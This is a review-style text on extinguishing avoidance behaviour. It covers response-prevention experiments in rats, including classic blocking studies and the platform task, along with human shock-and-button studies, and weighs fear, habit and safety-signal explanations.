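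Paula Martasian and colleagues (1992) also found that the spacing of the blocking matters little, in two experiments with 280 rats in all. In the first, some rats received 36 minutes of blocking in one session and others received it in several sessions over four days. In the second, rats received 24 minutes, either all at once or in parts during one day. Blocking reduced avoidance, and the massed and spread-out treatments did not differ significantly, even 30 days later.

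Baum (1969), in *Extinction of an avoidance response following response prevention*, also varied the length of blocking and found that longer blocking sped up extinction more. Too little blocking may even do harm. In a 1957 experiment that Logan lists, a short period of blocking made rats avoid more vigorously and for longer, while a long period had the opposite effect. The update rule cannot explain this, since under that rule every safe trial helps a little. Mowrer's theory can, because a rat that leaves at the height of its fear gets the most relief. But about 50 seconds of blocking did no such harm in Page and Hall's experiment, so there is no single duration below which blocking backfires.

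### Whether the advantage lasts

*Effects of blocking of the avoidance response* (Benline and Simmel, 1967) is the main dissenting paper among the early studies. Benline and Simmel gave rats 20 extinction trials a day for five days. The blocked rats at first made fewer avoidance responses than the control rats, but the difference shrank over the trials, and by the last day the groups performed about equally. Benline and Simmel concluded that blocking suppresses avoidance only temporarily.

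The shrinking difference between the groups does not by itself show that the suppression was temporary. Suppose the control rats run on 18 of the 20 trials on the first day and on 2 of them on the fifth, while the blocked rats run on 2 trials every day. The difference disappears only because the control rats run less. We could conclude that the suppression was temporary only if the blocked rats started running more often than they did at first.

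If the control rats did catch up, the experiment still counts against a strong claim for blocking, because 100 ordinary trials can achieve the same result more slowly. Ordinary trials would then be enough when there is time for them, but they would not help with dogs like Solomon's.

### Blocking compared with time spent near the signal

A blocked rat spends longer with the warning signal than a free rat, which usually ends the signal by running. In Riddle's experiment, the signal lasted 15 seconds on each blocked trial, while a free rat that ran at once heard or saw very little of it. The benefit of blocking might come entirely from this extra exposure rather than from preventing the rat from running.

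Among the experiments in Logan's index, a 1973 study by Baum found that prolonging the warning signal sped up extinction as much as blocking did. A 1983 study compared blocking with massed trials, which are ordinary extinction trials in quick succession, giving both groups of rats the same total exposure to the signal. The rats with massed trials stopped jumping sooner. So when exposure is equal, blocking has no obvious advantage and may be worse.

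Other researchers increased exposure to the warning signal without blocking the avoidance response. In a 1974 experiment, rats could run as usual, but the signal came back on for five seconds after each avoidance response, and they stopped running sooner. In a 1981 experiment, the signal stayed on for 0, 2, 5 or 10 seconds after the rat responded, and longer delays led to faster extinction. These results fit the idea that exposure is what speeds extinction, but, as in the plexiglass experiment, running also brought less relief, which could also explain them.

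Where the exposure takes place also seems to matter. In a 1971 experiment, rats stopped avoiding sooner if they had first spent time in the shock compartment without shocks, whereas time in the safe compartment made them avoid for longer. In 1977, researchers played the warning signal to rats for five minutes in a different place and found no effect on later avoidance. But in another experiment that year, brief blocking in a new or frightening place sped up extinction as much as blocking in the shock compartment did. On balance, the animal probably needs to meet the whole situation it fears, including the place.

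In a 1956 experiment, researchers paralysed dogs with curare, a drug that stops the muscles from responding to the nerves, and presented the warning signal without shock. When the dogs could move again, their avoidance extinguished faster. While paralysed, they could not have learned to crouch or groom in place of the avoidance response, so exposure to the signal was enough to speed extinction.

In passive avoidance, an animal stays away from a place it fears, so preventing the avoidance means putting the animal there. Dickson (1971) did this with rats in *An Analysis of Wolfe's Reciprocal Inhibition Principle*. Each rat had walked from a small safe area into a longer runway, where it received an inescapable 15-second shock. Dickson kept only the rats that afterwards stayed in the safe area for five minutes. Over the next three days, one group spent a total of 24 minutes shut in the runway,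 while other groups spent the same time shut in the safe area, in their home cages, or in a covered trash can.

After each session, Dickson opened the door of the safe area and measured how soon the rats went into the runway and how long they stayed. The rats that had been shut in the runway did much better than those from the safe area or the trash can, but no better than those that had waited in their home cages. Forced exposure would have looked very effective if the trash can had been the only control, but useless if the home cage had been. One possible reason is that the unfamiliar container kept the rats frightened. Another is that all the groups had 20 minutes of free access to the harmless runway after every session, which may have been a treatment too.

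These experiments give little reason to think that blocking works by any means other than exposure. Blocking is still useful, because an animal that runs at every signal otherwise gets almost no exposure.

### What the animal does while it is blocked

In his 1970 review, Baum considered three explanations for the effect of blocking. The animal's fear may fade, as two-factor theory implies. It may learn to do something else in the feared place, such as freezing or grooming, that competes with running. Or it may learn to relax there. According to Riddle, Baum concluded that some combination of these was needed to explain all the evidence.

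The explanations suggest different ways to speed up the treatment. Baum reported in 1969 that blocking worked better if a calm rat was in the box with the frightened one. This could be because company reduces fear, or because the frightened rat moves about more and learns movements that compete with avoidance.

Donald Corriveau and colleagues tested this in 1978 with 60 male rats. Some rats went through response prevention and others did not. They were either alone, with a calm companion that could move about, or with a calm companion that could not. The researchers measured how willing the rats were to approach the feared place, rather than counting avoidance responses. Response prevention improved the results on every measure, and having a companion had no effect. The researchers suggested that the rats in Baum's experiment had learned responses that were incompatible with avoidance, so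 they avoided less without being less afraid.

In a 1974 experiment in Logan's index, rats stopped avoiding sooner when three untrained rats were present during extinction, even if those rats were anaesthetised, but three objects had no such effect. An unconscious rat cannot show another how to behave calmly, so if company does speed up extinction, the other rats need not set an example.

Pleasant experiences during blocking have also given mixed results. In 1973, Baum and two colleagues trained, blocked and tested rats on each of four days. Electrodes in some of the rats' brains delivered rewarding stimulation during some of the blocked periods, which made the blocking more effective. Unpleasant stimulation made no significant difference. In another experiment that year, rewarding stimulation worked better than stimulation that only made the rats move.

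Food did not help in the same way. Riddle describes an experiment by Dennis Delprato, also from 1973, in which rats ate while he exposed them to the warning signal in gradual steps. They did about as badly as untreated rats, and worse than rats given the same steps without food. Delprato thought that the feeding had counteracted whatever made exposure work. Food may distract a hungry rat from the signal, whereas brain stimulation gives it nothing else to look at. No experiment here compared the two directly.

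### Strong shocks and long training

The strength of the shock used in training affects how much blocking an animal needs. Baum found in 1969 that blocking helped less after stronger shocks, as the worked example predicts. In an experiment published in 1971, he trained 80 rats with a shock of either 0.5 or 1.3 milliamperes and blocked half of the rats at each level before extinction. The blocked rats again stopped avoiding sooner. In a 1960 experiment that Logan lists, dogs trained with stronger shocks also avoided for longer under ordinary extinction. Solomon's dogs received very strong shocks, which may be one reason the barrier alone did so poorly.

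The kind of response also affects how fast avoidance extinguishes. Solomon compared experiments in which dogs learned to cross from one compartment to another with experiments in which they learned to lift a paw. Many of the dogs that had to cross began to avoid consistently after 5 to 15 trials, while those that had to lift a paw took roughly 200 to 600. Crossing was also harder to extinguish, so avoidance that took little training may still be hard to remove.

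In 1968 Baum found that extra avoidance training made blocking less effective when the training included shocks, but more effective when it did not. This counts against a simple habit explanation, under which any extra practice at avoiding should make blocking less effective. The shocks seem to have made avoidance harder to treat by giving the rats further evidence that the danger was real.

Other experiments in Logan's index give less clear-cut results. In a 1973 experiment, rats trained extensively to climb onto a ledge were very slow to stop, and blocking helped only when the researchers combined it with rewarding brain stimulation. In a 1978 experiment, extra training led rats that jumped up to avoid shock to stop sooner under ordinary extinction but later after flooding. It made no difference under either procedure for rats that ran between compartments.

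In rats that learned avoidance in a short time with moderate shocks, one to fifteen minutes of blocking is often enough to make the avoidance extinguish quickly, though a few rats keep avoiding. Rats trained with strong shocks need longer blocking. After long training, results vary so much with the task that no particular amount of blocking is reliable.

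## Animal experiments on remaining fear and returning avoidance

A rat that stops running after some time behind a closed door may have lost its fear of the warning signal, or it may be just as afraid but freeze instead. Researchers added separate tests of fear to distinguish between the two.

Experimenters commonly test for remaining fear in two ways. In an approach test, they put the animal in a safe place and time how long it takes to enter the compartment where it used to get shocks. In a conditioned suppression test, they play the warning signal while the animal presses a bar for food. Frightened animals press less, so the drop in pressing measures their fear. Approach tests measure fear less directly, because staying out of the compartment is itself passive avoidance.

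### Rats that stopped avoiding but stayed afraid

Page and Hall had sped up extinction by closing a door to block rats from running. In 1955 Page repeated the experiment and added an approach test. Riddle reports that the blocked rats again stopped running sooner than rats that had been free to run throughout, but took significantly longer to go back into the shock compartment when they had to. Coulter, Riccio and Page also reported faster extinction with persistent fear in 1969.

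One interpretation is that the blocked rats still feared the compartment but had learned a new way of coping with it. They stayed still because doing so had brought no shock.

The rats may also have had too little safe experience. If an experimenter tests each rat as soon as it stops running, the rats that stop soonest have had the fewest trials in which to lose their fear. In the worked example, the rat's estimate for staying on the shock side was −0.8 after 8 blocked trials, slightly better than the −1 for crossing, so it stayed. If the experimenter then puts it on the safe side, the rat estimates returning at −0.8 and remaining at 0, so it remains. The same rat, with the same estimate, therefore looks cured in a test of avoidance but frightened in a test of approach. More blocked trials would help by raising the estimate towards +1, the true value of staying on the shock side in this example.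 The estimate passes 0 on the eleventh trial, and the rat would then go back if the walk took no effort.

In a 1979 experiment that fits this explanation, the psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleague Gino found that 30 flooding trials reduced conditioned suppression but 20 did not. If it takes more trials to reduce fear than to stop avoidance, an experimenter who ends the trials when the avoidance stops will usually leave some fear behind.

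Riddle also tested for fear after blocking rats behind a closed door for 20 trials of 15 seconds, or five minutes in total. After 24 hours without food, the rats started in the safe black compartment, with food pellets in the white compartment where they had received shocks. The blocked rats took 129 seconds on average to enter the white compartment, and the control rats took 117. This difference was not significant, so the experiment did not confirm that blocking leaves more fear than ordinary extinction, but blocking had not made the rats any less afraid either.

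A third group in the same experiment could run throughout, but Riddle changed the signal. The rats got ten trials with a new tone added to the light that had preceded the shock, then ten with the tone alone, and finally the light alone. They took 49 seconds on average to go in for the food. Only four of the 12 had met the criterion for stopping avoidance, fewer than in either of the other groups. So the group in which the fewest rats stopped avoiding seemed the least afraid, although its advantage in the fear test fell just short of significance.

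### Freezing and exploring behind the door

If blocked rats learn a competing response, what they do during the block should affect how much fear remains. In *Fear reduction in rats through avoidance blocking*, Spring, Prochaska and Smith (1974) trained rats to avoid shock in an alley, blocked the response once for 25 minutes, and grouped the rats by how they behaved during that time. Some moved about and sniffed, while others froze, groomed or seemed agitated. When the rats later encountered the warning signal again, those that had explored showed less fear than untreated rats. According to Riddle, those that had not explored showed more fear than untreated rats.

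Blocking can reduce fear in some animals and perhaps increase it in others. This would help explain why experiments disagree, since an average over both kinds of rat could show either less fear or more. In the 1978 experiment by Corriveau and colleagues, for example, blocked rats were more willing to approach the feared place on every measure.

It is less clear that exploring caused the fear to fall, because Spring and colleagues did not assign rats to explore or freeze. Rats that were less afraid from the start, or that lost their fear quickly, would have begun to explore sooner. Freezing may be a learned response that competes with running, but it is also the standard sign of fear in rats, so a rat that freezes for 25 minutes may just be very frightened.

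Relaxation theory has a similar problem. It holds that a rat with enough time in the feared place begins to relax there, and that the place then becomes associated with relaxation, which displaces the fear. Exploring counts as a sign of relaxation, so the results of Spring and colleagues fit the theory, but they would also make sense if the fear had faded first and the rat had relaxed as a result. Separating these possibilities would require changing what the rats do while blocked and then measuring their fear. Adding a calm companion was an attempt at this, but it made no difference in the experiment by Corriveau and colleagues.

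Unfinished extinction is the simplest of these explanations because it needs no extra learning process. It less easily explains the finding that some rats end up more afraid than untreated rats, because safe trials should never add fear. If that finding is reliable, being trapped with the warning signal must itself frighten some animals.

Mineka reviewed this literature in 1979 and argued that fear and avoidance often change independently. Animals can stop avoiding while still afraid, and well-trained animals can keep avoiding with little sign of fear. Experimenters therefore need to measure both, preferably at the same time in the same animal.

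### The platform task

Gregory Quirk's group at the University of Puerto Rico uses a task that does this. Hungry rats first learn to press a bar for food in a box with a small platform in the opposite corner. The researchers then play a 30-second tone that ends with a two-second shock through the floor. A rat on the platform avoids the shock but can't reach the bar. The tone comes nine times a day, about three minutes apart, and the rats return to the bar in between.

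The researchers record how much of the tone the rat spends on the platform, how much of it the rat spends frozen, and how far its pressing drops. They calculate the drop as

suppression = 100 × (rate before the tone − rate during the tone) / (rate before the tone + rate during the tone)

A rat that presses 12 times a minute before the tone and 4 during it has a suppression of 50%, and one that stops pressing has a suppression of 100%.

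The task differs from the older ones in three useful ways. A rat can freeze on the platform, so it can freeze and avoid at the same time. It gives up food when it avoids. The tone also continues after the rat steps onto the platform, so the rat doesn't get the escape from the tone that Mowrer's theory requires, though it may still get some relief from being somewhere safe.

Temporarily switching off parts of the brain affects fear and avoidance differently in this task. Rodriguez-Romaguera and Quirk, in *Extinction of Conditioned Fear and Avoidance*, summarise the results:

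| Area switched off | Avoidance | Freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Less | Less |
| Prelimbic cortex | Less | No change |
| Ventral striatum | Less | More |

One interpretation is that the amygdala stores the link between tone and shock, the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex uses that link to decide whether to avoid, and the ventral striatum turns the decision into movement. When the ventral striatum is inactivated, the rat still expects a shock but doesn't get onto the platform, so it freezes. If this is right, a treatment could change the decision or the movement without changing the expectation of shock.

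### A quarter of the rats still avoided

Rodriguez-Romaguera, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *An Avoidance-Based Rodent Model of Exposure With Response Prevention Therapy*, combined the platform task with response prevention. They trained 59 male rats for ten days. On each of the next three days, they blocked the platform with a transparent barrier and played the tone 15 times without shock. The following day, they removed the barrier and played the tone again.

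On average, the treatment worked. Time on the platform fell from 83% of the tone at the end of training to 38%, and freezing fell from 25% to 6%. But the average hid large differences between rats:

- 32 rats avoided less than 40% as much as before.
- 12 rats avoided between 40% and 80% as much.
- 15 rats, a quarter of the total, avoided more than 80% as much.

These 15 rats had heard the tone without shock for a total of more than 22 minutes. In the classic experiments, blocking the avoidance response for one to fifteen minutes was often enough for it to extinguish quickly.

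At the end of training, the 15 persistent avoiders used the platform no more than the rats that later improved. They froze slightly more, and continued to freeze more throughout the blocked sessions and at the test. They also spent more time looking towards the platform in the first two blocked sessions. This difference was gone by the third session, yet they used the platform as soon as they could reach it. When attempts to avoid stop during treatment, that is therefore weak evidence that avoidance has gone.

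The persistent avoiders' greater fear suggests, but does not prove, that fear caused their avoidance. Rodriguez-Romaguera and colleagues point out that some animals keep avoiding without unusual fear. They suggest combining the treatment with propranolol, a drug that reduces fear in rats without impairing its extinction. If fear causes the avoidance, fewer rats should then keep avoiding.

The experiment had no group that heard the tone without shock while the platform remained open, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the barrier. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* notes that earlier work with this task found that about 25% of rats were persistent avoiders, with or without response prevention. The barrier may add little here because a rat on the platform still hears the whole tone. Hunger also draws the rat back onto the floor, where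 it can learn that the shock has stopped.

Blocking may still change the kind of avoidance that remains. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* compares the brains of rats that kept avoiding after extinction with or without blocking. The prelimbic cortex and the ventral striatum were unusually active in both groups. Only the rats treated without blocking also had an overactive basal amygdala and an underactive infralimbic cortex, which normally helps to extinguish fear. This fits the idea that avoidance left over after blocking is more often habit than fear, but the extra freezing of the 15 persistent avoiders in the 2016 experiment does not fit it well.

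### Stopping the avoidance and leaving the fear

Rodriguez-Romaguera and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining avoidance by targeting the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area that helps assign value to actions and is often overactive in people with OCD. In a new set of rats, they used freezing early in the blocked sessions to predict which animals would keep avoiding. Just before the test without the barrier, they injected some rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences the area, and the others with saline.

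| Rats | Injection | Time on platform | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High freezing | Saline | 64% | 40% |
| High freezing | Muscimol | 8% | 38% |
| Low freezing | Saline | 13% | 9% |
| Low freezing | Muscimol | 52% | 8% |

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex nearly abolished avoidance in the frightened rats and brought it back in the calm ones. It did not change how much either group froze. So an overactive orbitofrontal cortex cannot fully explain persistent avoidance. The researchers suggest that some neurons in the area drive avoidance and others inhibit it. The groups had only five to ten rats each, but the effects were large.

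The calm rats are more informative than the others. They had gone through the same treatment and showed little fear, but more than 22 minutes of tones with avoidance blocked had not removed their ability to avoid. Switching off one part of the brain brought the avoidance back, so they must have kept the old response and suppressed it.

In another experiment, the researchers implanted electrodes in the ventral striatum of 12 of the rats that had kept avoiding. Doctors stimulate the corresponding area in people with severe OCD that other treatments have not relieved. Six of the rats received three hours of stimulation during an additional blocked session, and the other six received none. The next day, with the stimulation off and the barrier gone, the unstimulated rats spent 66% of the tone on the platform, while the stimulated rats spent none of it there.

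The stimulated rats had stopped avoiding, but they were just as frightened as the others. They froze for 82% of the tone, compared with 76% for the others, and their suppression of pressing was 87%, so they collected hardly any food. Recording only avoidance would have made this look like a complete success. It is unknown whether more sessions would have reduced their fear, now that they stayed on the floor.

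### Eight and twenty days of training

People with OCD have often performed their rituals for years before treatment, whereas rats in most experiments have practiced avoidance for days. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (Martínez-Rivera, Sánchez-Navarro and colleagues, 2020) therefore varied the length of training. 38 male rats trained on the platform task for 8 days and another 40 for 20 days. Both groups then spent four days with the barrier in place, hearing 15 tones a day without shock.

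By the end of training, the two groups behaved almost identically during the tone. Rats trained for 8 days spent 89.1% of it on the platform, compared with 89.6% for those trained for 20 days, and the groups froze for 34.7% and 34.6% of it, respectively.

The two groups began to differ when the barrier went in. The rats with 8 days of training gradually stopped freezing. Those with 20 days went on freezing much more and also pressed less between tones, as if the box itself now frightened them. The researchers then removed the barrier, played a single tone, and classed a rat's avoidance as persistent if it spent at least 70% of the tone on the platform. Of the rats with 8 days of training, 14 of 38 (37%) met this criterion, compared with 30 of 40 (75%) of those with 20 days.

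Additional shocks can hardly explain this. The rats had learned to avoid so well that the 12 extra days brought only 2.7 more shocks on average (20.7 instead of 18.0). The simple update rule doesn't explain the difference either, because successful avoidance leaves the estimate for staying on the floor unchanged. The result also conflicts with Baum's 1968 finding that extra training without shocks made blocking more effective, although the tasks and the amounts of training were very different.

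Martínez-Rivera and colleagues suggest that the rats had come to depend on the platform and became anxious when they lost it. The rats with longer training had spent 77 minutes on it during tones, compared with 28 minutes for the others. After the test, some rats from each group went into a raised maze with open and enclosed arms, a standard test of anxiety. Those with longer training spent less time in the open arms. If they are right, the barrier itself frightened the rats and slowed the learning it was meant to allow.

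Time is another possible cause, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out. With the longer training, 21 days passed between the first shock and the first blocked session, instead of 9, and fear memories can change as they age. A group with 8 days of training followed by a 12-day wait would help separate the effect of time from the effect of more training.

Longer treatment made up for the longer training. In a second experiment with new rats, the researchers blocked one group for ten days instead of four:

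| Training | Blocking | Rats | Still avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 4 days | 16 | 38% |
| 20 days | 4 days | 18 | Significantly more |
| 20 days | 10 days | 19 | 37% |

Ten days of blocking also brought freezing down to the level of the rats with shorter training. This is encouraging because it means long practice had delayed the effect of treatment without preventing it. But more than a third of the rats still avoided after 150 tones without shock. The experiment did not include rats with 8 days of training and 10 days of blocking, so it is unclear whether more treatment would reduce that proportion or some rats would keep avoiding however long it lasted.

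### Habit or fear

Martínez-Rivera and colleagues thought that after 20 days of practice the rats were more likely acting on fear than out of habit. The rats with longer training had frozen more while blocked, which a habit would not explain. They add that the avoidance may have been habitual during training and become deliberate again when the barrier upset the routine. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, however, cites the experiment as evidence that the practice had turned avoidance into a habit.

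The result of one of their follow-up tests looks more like habit. The day after the first test, they removed both the barrier and the platform and played the tone again. Rats with 8 days of training now spent 39% of the tone in the corner where the platform had been, down from 86% on the platform. Rats with 20 days spent 85% of it there, almost the same as before, although the bare corner offered no protection. Habit could explain this, but so could a belief that the corner was safe, since the rats had never been shocked there. The test included only five rats with the longer training.

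A better test would make avoidance useless, for example by giving shocks on the platform as well as on the floor. A rat acting on its expectations should then stop going to the platform sooner than a rat acting from habit. The researchers mention this kind of test but did not run it.

Martínez-Rivera and colleagues also examined the rats' brains for c-Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Among rats with 8 days of training, those that kept avoiding had more active neurons in the core of the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum. Among rats with 20 days, the persistent avoiders showed no extra activity in any of the 20 regions examined. The minority that had stopped avoiding had more activity where the insular and orbital cortex meet, and in part of the thalamus. The researchers conclude that long training moves avoidance to a different circuit, and that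 rats have to recruit additional brain areas to overcome it.

These findings are much less secure than the behavioral ones. Each group had three to eight rats. The overall analysis did not show that the differences between groups varied by region, so some of the differences found in single regions may be due to chance.

### The barrier as a safety signal

If rats keep separate estimates for the tone with and without the barrier, putting the barrier back should stop the avoidance again. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues tested this an hour after the first test by playing another tone to the rats that had kept avoiding. The barrier was still absent for some rats. For others, it was in a neighbouring corner, visible but not blocking the platform.

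| Training | Barrier at retest | Time on platform, first test | Time on platform, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | Absent | 89% | 28% |
| 8 days | In another corner | 85% | 17% |
| 20 days | Absent | 87% | 70% |
| 20 days | In another corner | 89% | 29% |

When the barrier was present, the rats with longer training mostly stayed off the platform, even though they could reach it. They stepped onto it much more often when the barrier was absent. The researchers suggest that the barrier had become a safety signal because it had first appeared when the shocks stopped. The rats seem to have learned that the tone was harmless when the barrier was there.

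Many of the rats that kept avoiding after four days of treatment had correctly learned, but only that they were safe while the barrier was in place. They returned to their old behavior when it was removed. A patient who can touch a door handle only with the therapist in the room may be in a similar position.

An alternative explanation is that any new object in the corner would have distracted the rats or drawn them off the platform. The experiment had no group with an unfamiliar object, so it cannot rule this out.

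The rats with shorter training hardly needed the barrier, since their avoidance fell from 89% to 28% after a single tone without it. Some of this fall was to be expected, because the researchers had picked these rats for their high scores, which tend to be partly luck. But they had picked the rats with longer training in the same way, and those rats' avoidance fell much less. So after 8 days of training, much of what looked like persistent avoidance on the first test was a brief reaction to a changed box, which makes one test with one tone a weak basis for deciding that a treatment has failed.

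Removing the barrier also affected fear. Rats with 8 days of training froze more at the first test than they had at the end of the blocked sessions. In the 2016 experiment, Rodriguez-Romaguera and colleagues found that rats pressed less once the barrier was gone, even before the tone came on. The researchers suggest that the rats may have taken the barrier's removal as a sign that the shocks were about to return.

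After treatment, an experimenter could leave the barrier in view as an aid and remove it gradually. But the rat might attribute its safety to the barrier and never learn that the tone is harmless without it. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasted when they took the barrier away again.

### Two days of training

*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* seems to contradict these results. In the same task, former avoiders lost their fear about as fast as their partners, which could not avoid the shocks. This was true even in experiments where the former avoiders still had the platform during extinction, although the researchers had expected the platform to slow them down.

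In one of these experiments, rats had four days of extinction with the platform open, and none met the criterion for persistent avoidance. In another, after two days of extinction, two of 11 rats met it.

The researchers' explanation is that avoiding cost the rats food. Cost may well matter, but it cannot explain the difference from the Puerto Rican experiments, where rats on the platform lost food as well. Length of training is a better candidate. The rats in the 2024 study had only two days of avoidance training, compared with 8, 10 or 20 in the others. The results then form a rough pattern:

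| Study | Avoidance training | Treatment | Still avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A history of avoidance* | 2 days | 4 days, platform open | None |
| Martínez-Rivera and colleagues | 8 days | 4 days, platform blocked | 37% |
| Rodriguez-Romaguera and colleagues | 10 days | 3 days, platform blocked | 25% |
| Martínez-Rivera and colleagues | 20 days | 4 days, platform blocked | 75% |

The studies used different definitions of persistent avoidance, so small differences between the rows mean little. Only the comparison between 8 and 20 days comes from a single experiment.

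The 2024 study's design separates the effect of avoiding from the effect of the shocks well, but only over a short period. Each partner received a shock only when the avoider failed to avoid. Once the avoiders had become good at it, longer training would have exposed their partners to the tone repeatedly without shock, which is extinction.

Rats also differ in how much losing food affects their avoidance. Bravo-Rivera, Rubio-Arzola and colleagues (2018), in *Approach/avoidance conflict training reveals distinct behavioral phenotypes for conflict resolution*, made the choice harder by offering food only during the tone that predicted a shock. Of 70 male rats, 19 stayed on the platform for the whole tone and went without food, 21 went for the food and hardly avoided the shock, and 30 pressed the bar for food first and stepped onto the platform later in the tone. Losing food alone is unlikely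 to end avoidance in rats like the first 19 after the danger has gone.

Most of these findings come from male rats. The 2024 study cites work in which females gave up avoidance more slowly on the same task, so figures such as 25% and 37% may be too low for rats in general.

### Avoidance that comes back later

A rat that passes the first test without the barrier may still start avoiding again later. In the last experiment of *A history of avoidance*, the researchers played the tone again a week after extinction. Freezing and suppression of pressing had both risen significantly, by about the same amount in the former avoiders and their partners. Avoidance also rose, but the increase was significant only in an unplanned comparison. The latent-cause theory predicts that fear will return with time. Because the platform was open during extinction, the result does not show whether blocking it would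 have made the improvement last longer.

A reminder shock had less consistent effects. After one shock of 0.4 milliamps, the former avoiders pressed the bar more readily during the tone than their partners did, which might mean that a history of avoidance gives some protection. In the next experiment, a shock twice as strong was followed by less freezing rather than more. Avoidance on the first tone increased, but this comparison was again unplanned. Because freezing and avoidance changed in opposite directions, the result doesn't support a firm conclusion about reminder shocks.

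Work on specific connections in the brain gives more direct evidence that the old avoidance survives treatment. In a 2018 conference abstract from Quirk's laboratory, Martínez-Rivera and others studied the connection from the orbital and insular cortex to the prelimbic cortex. They gave rats four days of response prevention, then used light to silence this connection during the test without the barrier. This brought avoidance back, and the rats were still avoiding seven days later. Silencing the same connection before treatment had no effect on ordinary avoidance.

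When the researchers silenced the connection to the amygdala instead, there was no immediate effect. A week later, those rats also avoided, although the light had been off since the first test. Activity in this connection during the first unblocked test therefore seems to help determine whether the treatment lasts.

Another abstract, by Maria Diehl and others, describes the opposite manipulation. After extinction, the researchers used light to activate the connection from the prelimbic cortex to the amygdala. The rats then spent 25% of the tone on the platform, compared with 3% for control rats. The result is preliminary because each group had only three rats, but it is consistent with the others. Extinction had stopped the rats from avoiding without erasing what they had learned about the platform.

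## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike rats, people can report whether they expect a shock, so researchers can check more directly whether someone who has stopped avoiding has also stopped believing in the danger.

### A lamp, a shock and a button

Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, used a computer task that is typical of this research. Participants saw a picture of an office with a desk lamp. If the lamp turned blue, a shock to the forearm followed about nine seconds later. If it turned yellow, no shock came. The researchers explained this beforehand and adjusted the shock for each participant until it was uncomfortable but not painful. After two shocks, a red button began to appear on the screen for two seconds in each trial, and clicking it cancelled the shock. The whole experiment ran without a break:

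| Phase | Blue-lamp trials | Button | Shock after the blue lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear conditioning | 2 | Absent | Always |
| Avoidance training | 8 | Present | Unless the participant clicks |
| Response prevention | 8 or 12 | Absent | Never |
| Return of the button | 4 | Present | Never |
| Second removal of the button | 4 | Absent | Never |

Each phase had equal numbers of yellow and blue trials, so the researchers could use the yellow trials to see how people responded to a similar picture that had always been safe. On every trial, participants rated the situation as safe, uncertain or dangerous. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which increases when people sweat slightly from fear or excitement.

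The lamp stayed on after a click, like the tone in the platform task. A 2025 review, *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, recommends this arrangement. In many designs the avoidance response also ends the warning signal, so researchers cannot tell whether fear falls while the signal continues.

### What people learn while the button works

In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) tested the main disagreement between Mowrer's theory and the expectancy account. They taught people to expect a shock after a warning signal and to avoid it by pressing a button. They then presented the signal without shock to two groups, only one of which could still press the button.

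Afterwards, the researchers tested both groups without the button. People who had been unable to press it now expected the shock less, and their skin conductance responses had also fallen. Those who had been able to press it still gave high expectancy ratings and showed strong skin conductance responses. These results fit the expectancy account and count against Mowrer's theory.

Treanor and Barry, in *Treatment of Avoidance Behavior as an Adjunct to Exposure Therapy*, explain this with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a relative of the update rule in the worked example. This rule adds up the predictions of everything present before it calculates the error:

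change in prediction = a(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the outcome, ΣV is the sum of the predictions, and a is the learning rate. Suppose the signal predicts a shock with a strength of 1, and pressing the button predicts safety with a strength of −1. The sum is 0 and no shock comes, so the error is 0 and the signal remains just as threatening. Without the button, the sum is 1 and there is still no shock, so the error is −1 and the signal starts to become less threatening.

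In *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, participants went through extinction with a precaution that ruled out the threat, one that only reduced it, or none. The precaution that ruled out the threat prevented extinction learning in both experiments.

### When the button comes back

Lovibond and colleagues showed that blocking helps people correct a false belief, but they did not examine whether people would then stop avoiding. Vervliet and Indekeu tested this with 20 people aged 17 to 21, 18 of them women.

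During avoidance training, the participants' danger ratings for the blue lamp gradually fell. When the button disappeared, the ratings jumped back to about their level before the button was introduced, and skin conductance rose. Both then fell over the blocked trials, but even at the end, people rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one. This difference was no smaller in the group with 12 blocked trials than in the group with 8.

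When the button returned, people started clicking again. They clicked less than during training, but much more for the blue lamp than for the yellow one. Their danger ratings stayed low and rose only when the researchers took the button away a second time, although Dymond's review and Treanor and Barry's both describe fear as returning along with the button.

The low ratings are weak evidence that the fear had gone, because participants rated the danger after their chance to click. Anyone who had just clicked had reason to feel safe, whatever they believed about the lamp.

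The later rise is more surprising. When the button disappeared again, people rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than they had at the end of the blocked trials, although no shock had come in between. Clicking should have preserved any remaining perceived threat without increasing it. Perhaps people infer danger from their own precautions. *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues, 2022) reports that precautions against something harmless can make it seem more threatening. Skin conductance did not show the same selective rise for the blue lamp, so the change may have been more in belief than in bodily fear.

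Vervliet and Indekeu repeated the experiment with 20 other people, but left the button on the screen and asked them not to click it. This is closer to ERP, which also relies on people's cooperation. Nobody clicked during the blocked phase. Avoidance returned again once the researchers allowed clicking, but it had fallen further than in the experiment that removed the button.

Across both experiments, people with higher trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious) clicked more often for the harmless yellow lamp during training (r = 0.35). Their needless clicking also fell more after the blocked phase (r = 0.46). The researchers see the larger drop as a benefit of treatment for anxious people, although clicking could also fall furthest in those who clicked most to begin with.

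### The button as part of the context

Fear lost in one place often returns in another, which is called renewal. Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that adding or removing the button may work like a change of place. People learn that the blue lamp is safe when there is no button, and bringing the button back puts them in a different situation. The barrier may have had a similar effect on rats in the platform task.

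The experiment with instructions supports this idea. The button was visible throughout the blocked phase, so less changed when people could use it again, and they avoided less. But this comparison is between two separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups. People who have just been asked not to click may also suspect that the experimenter would still prefer them not to.

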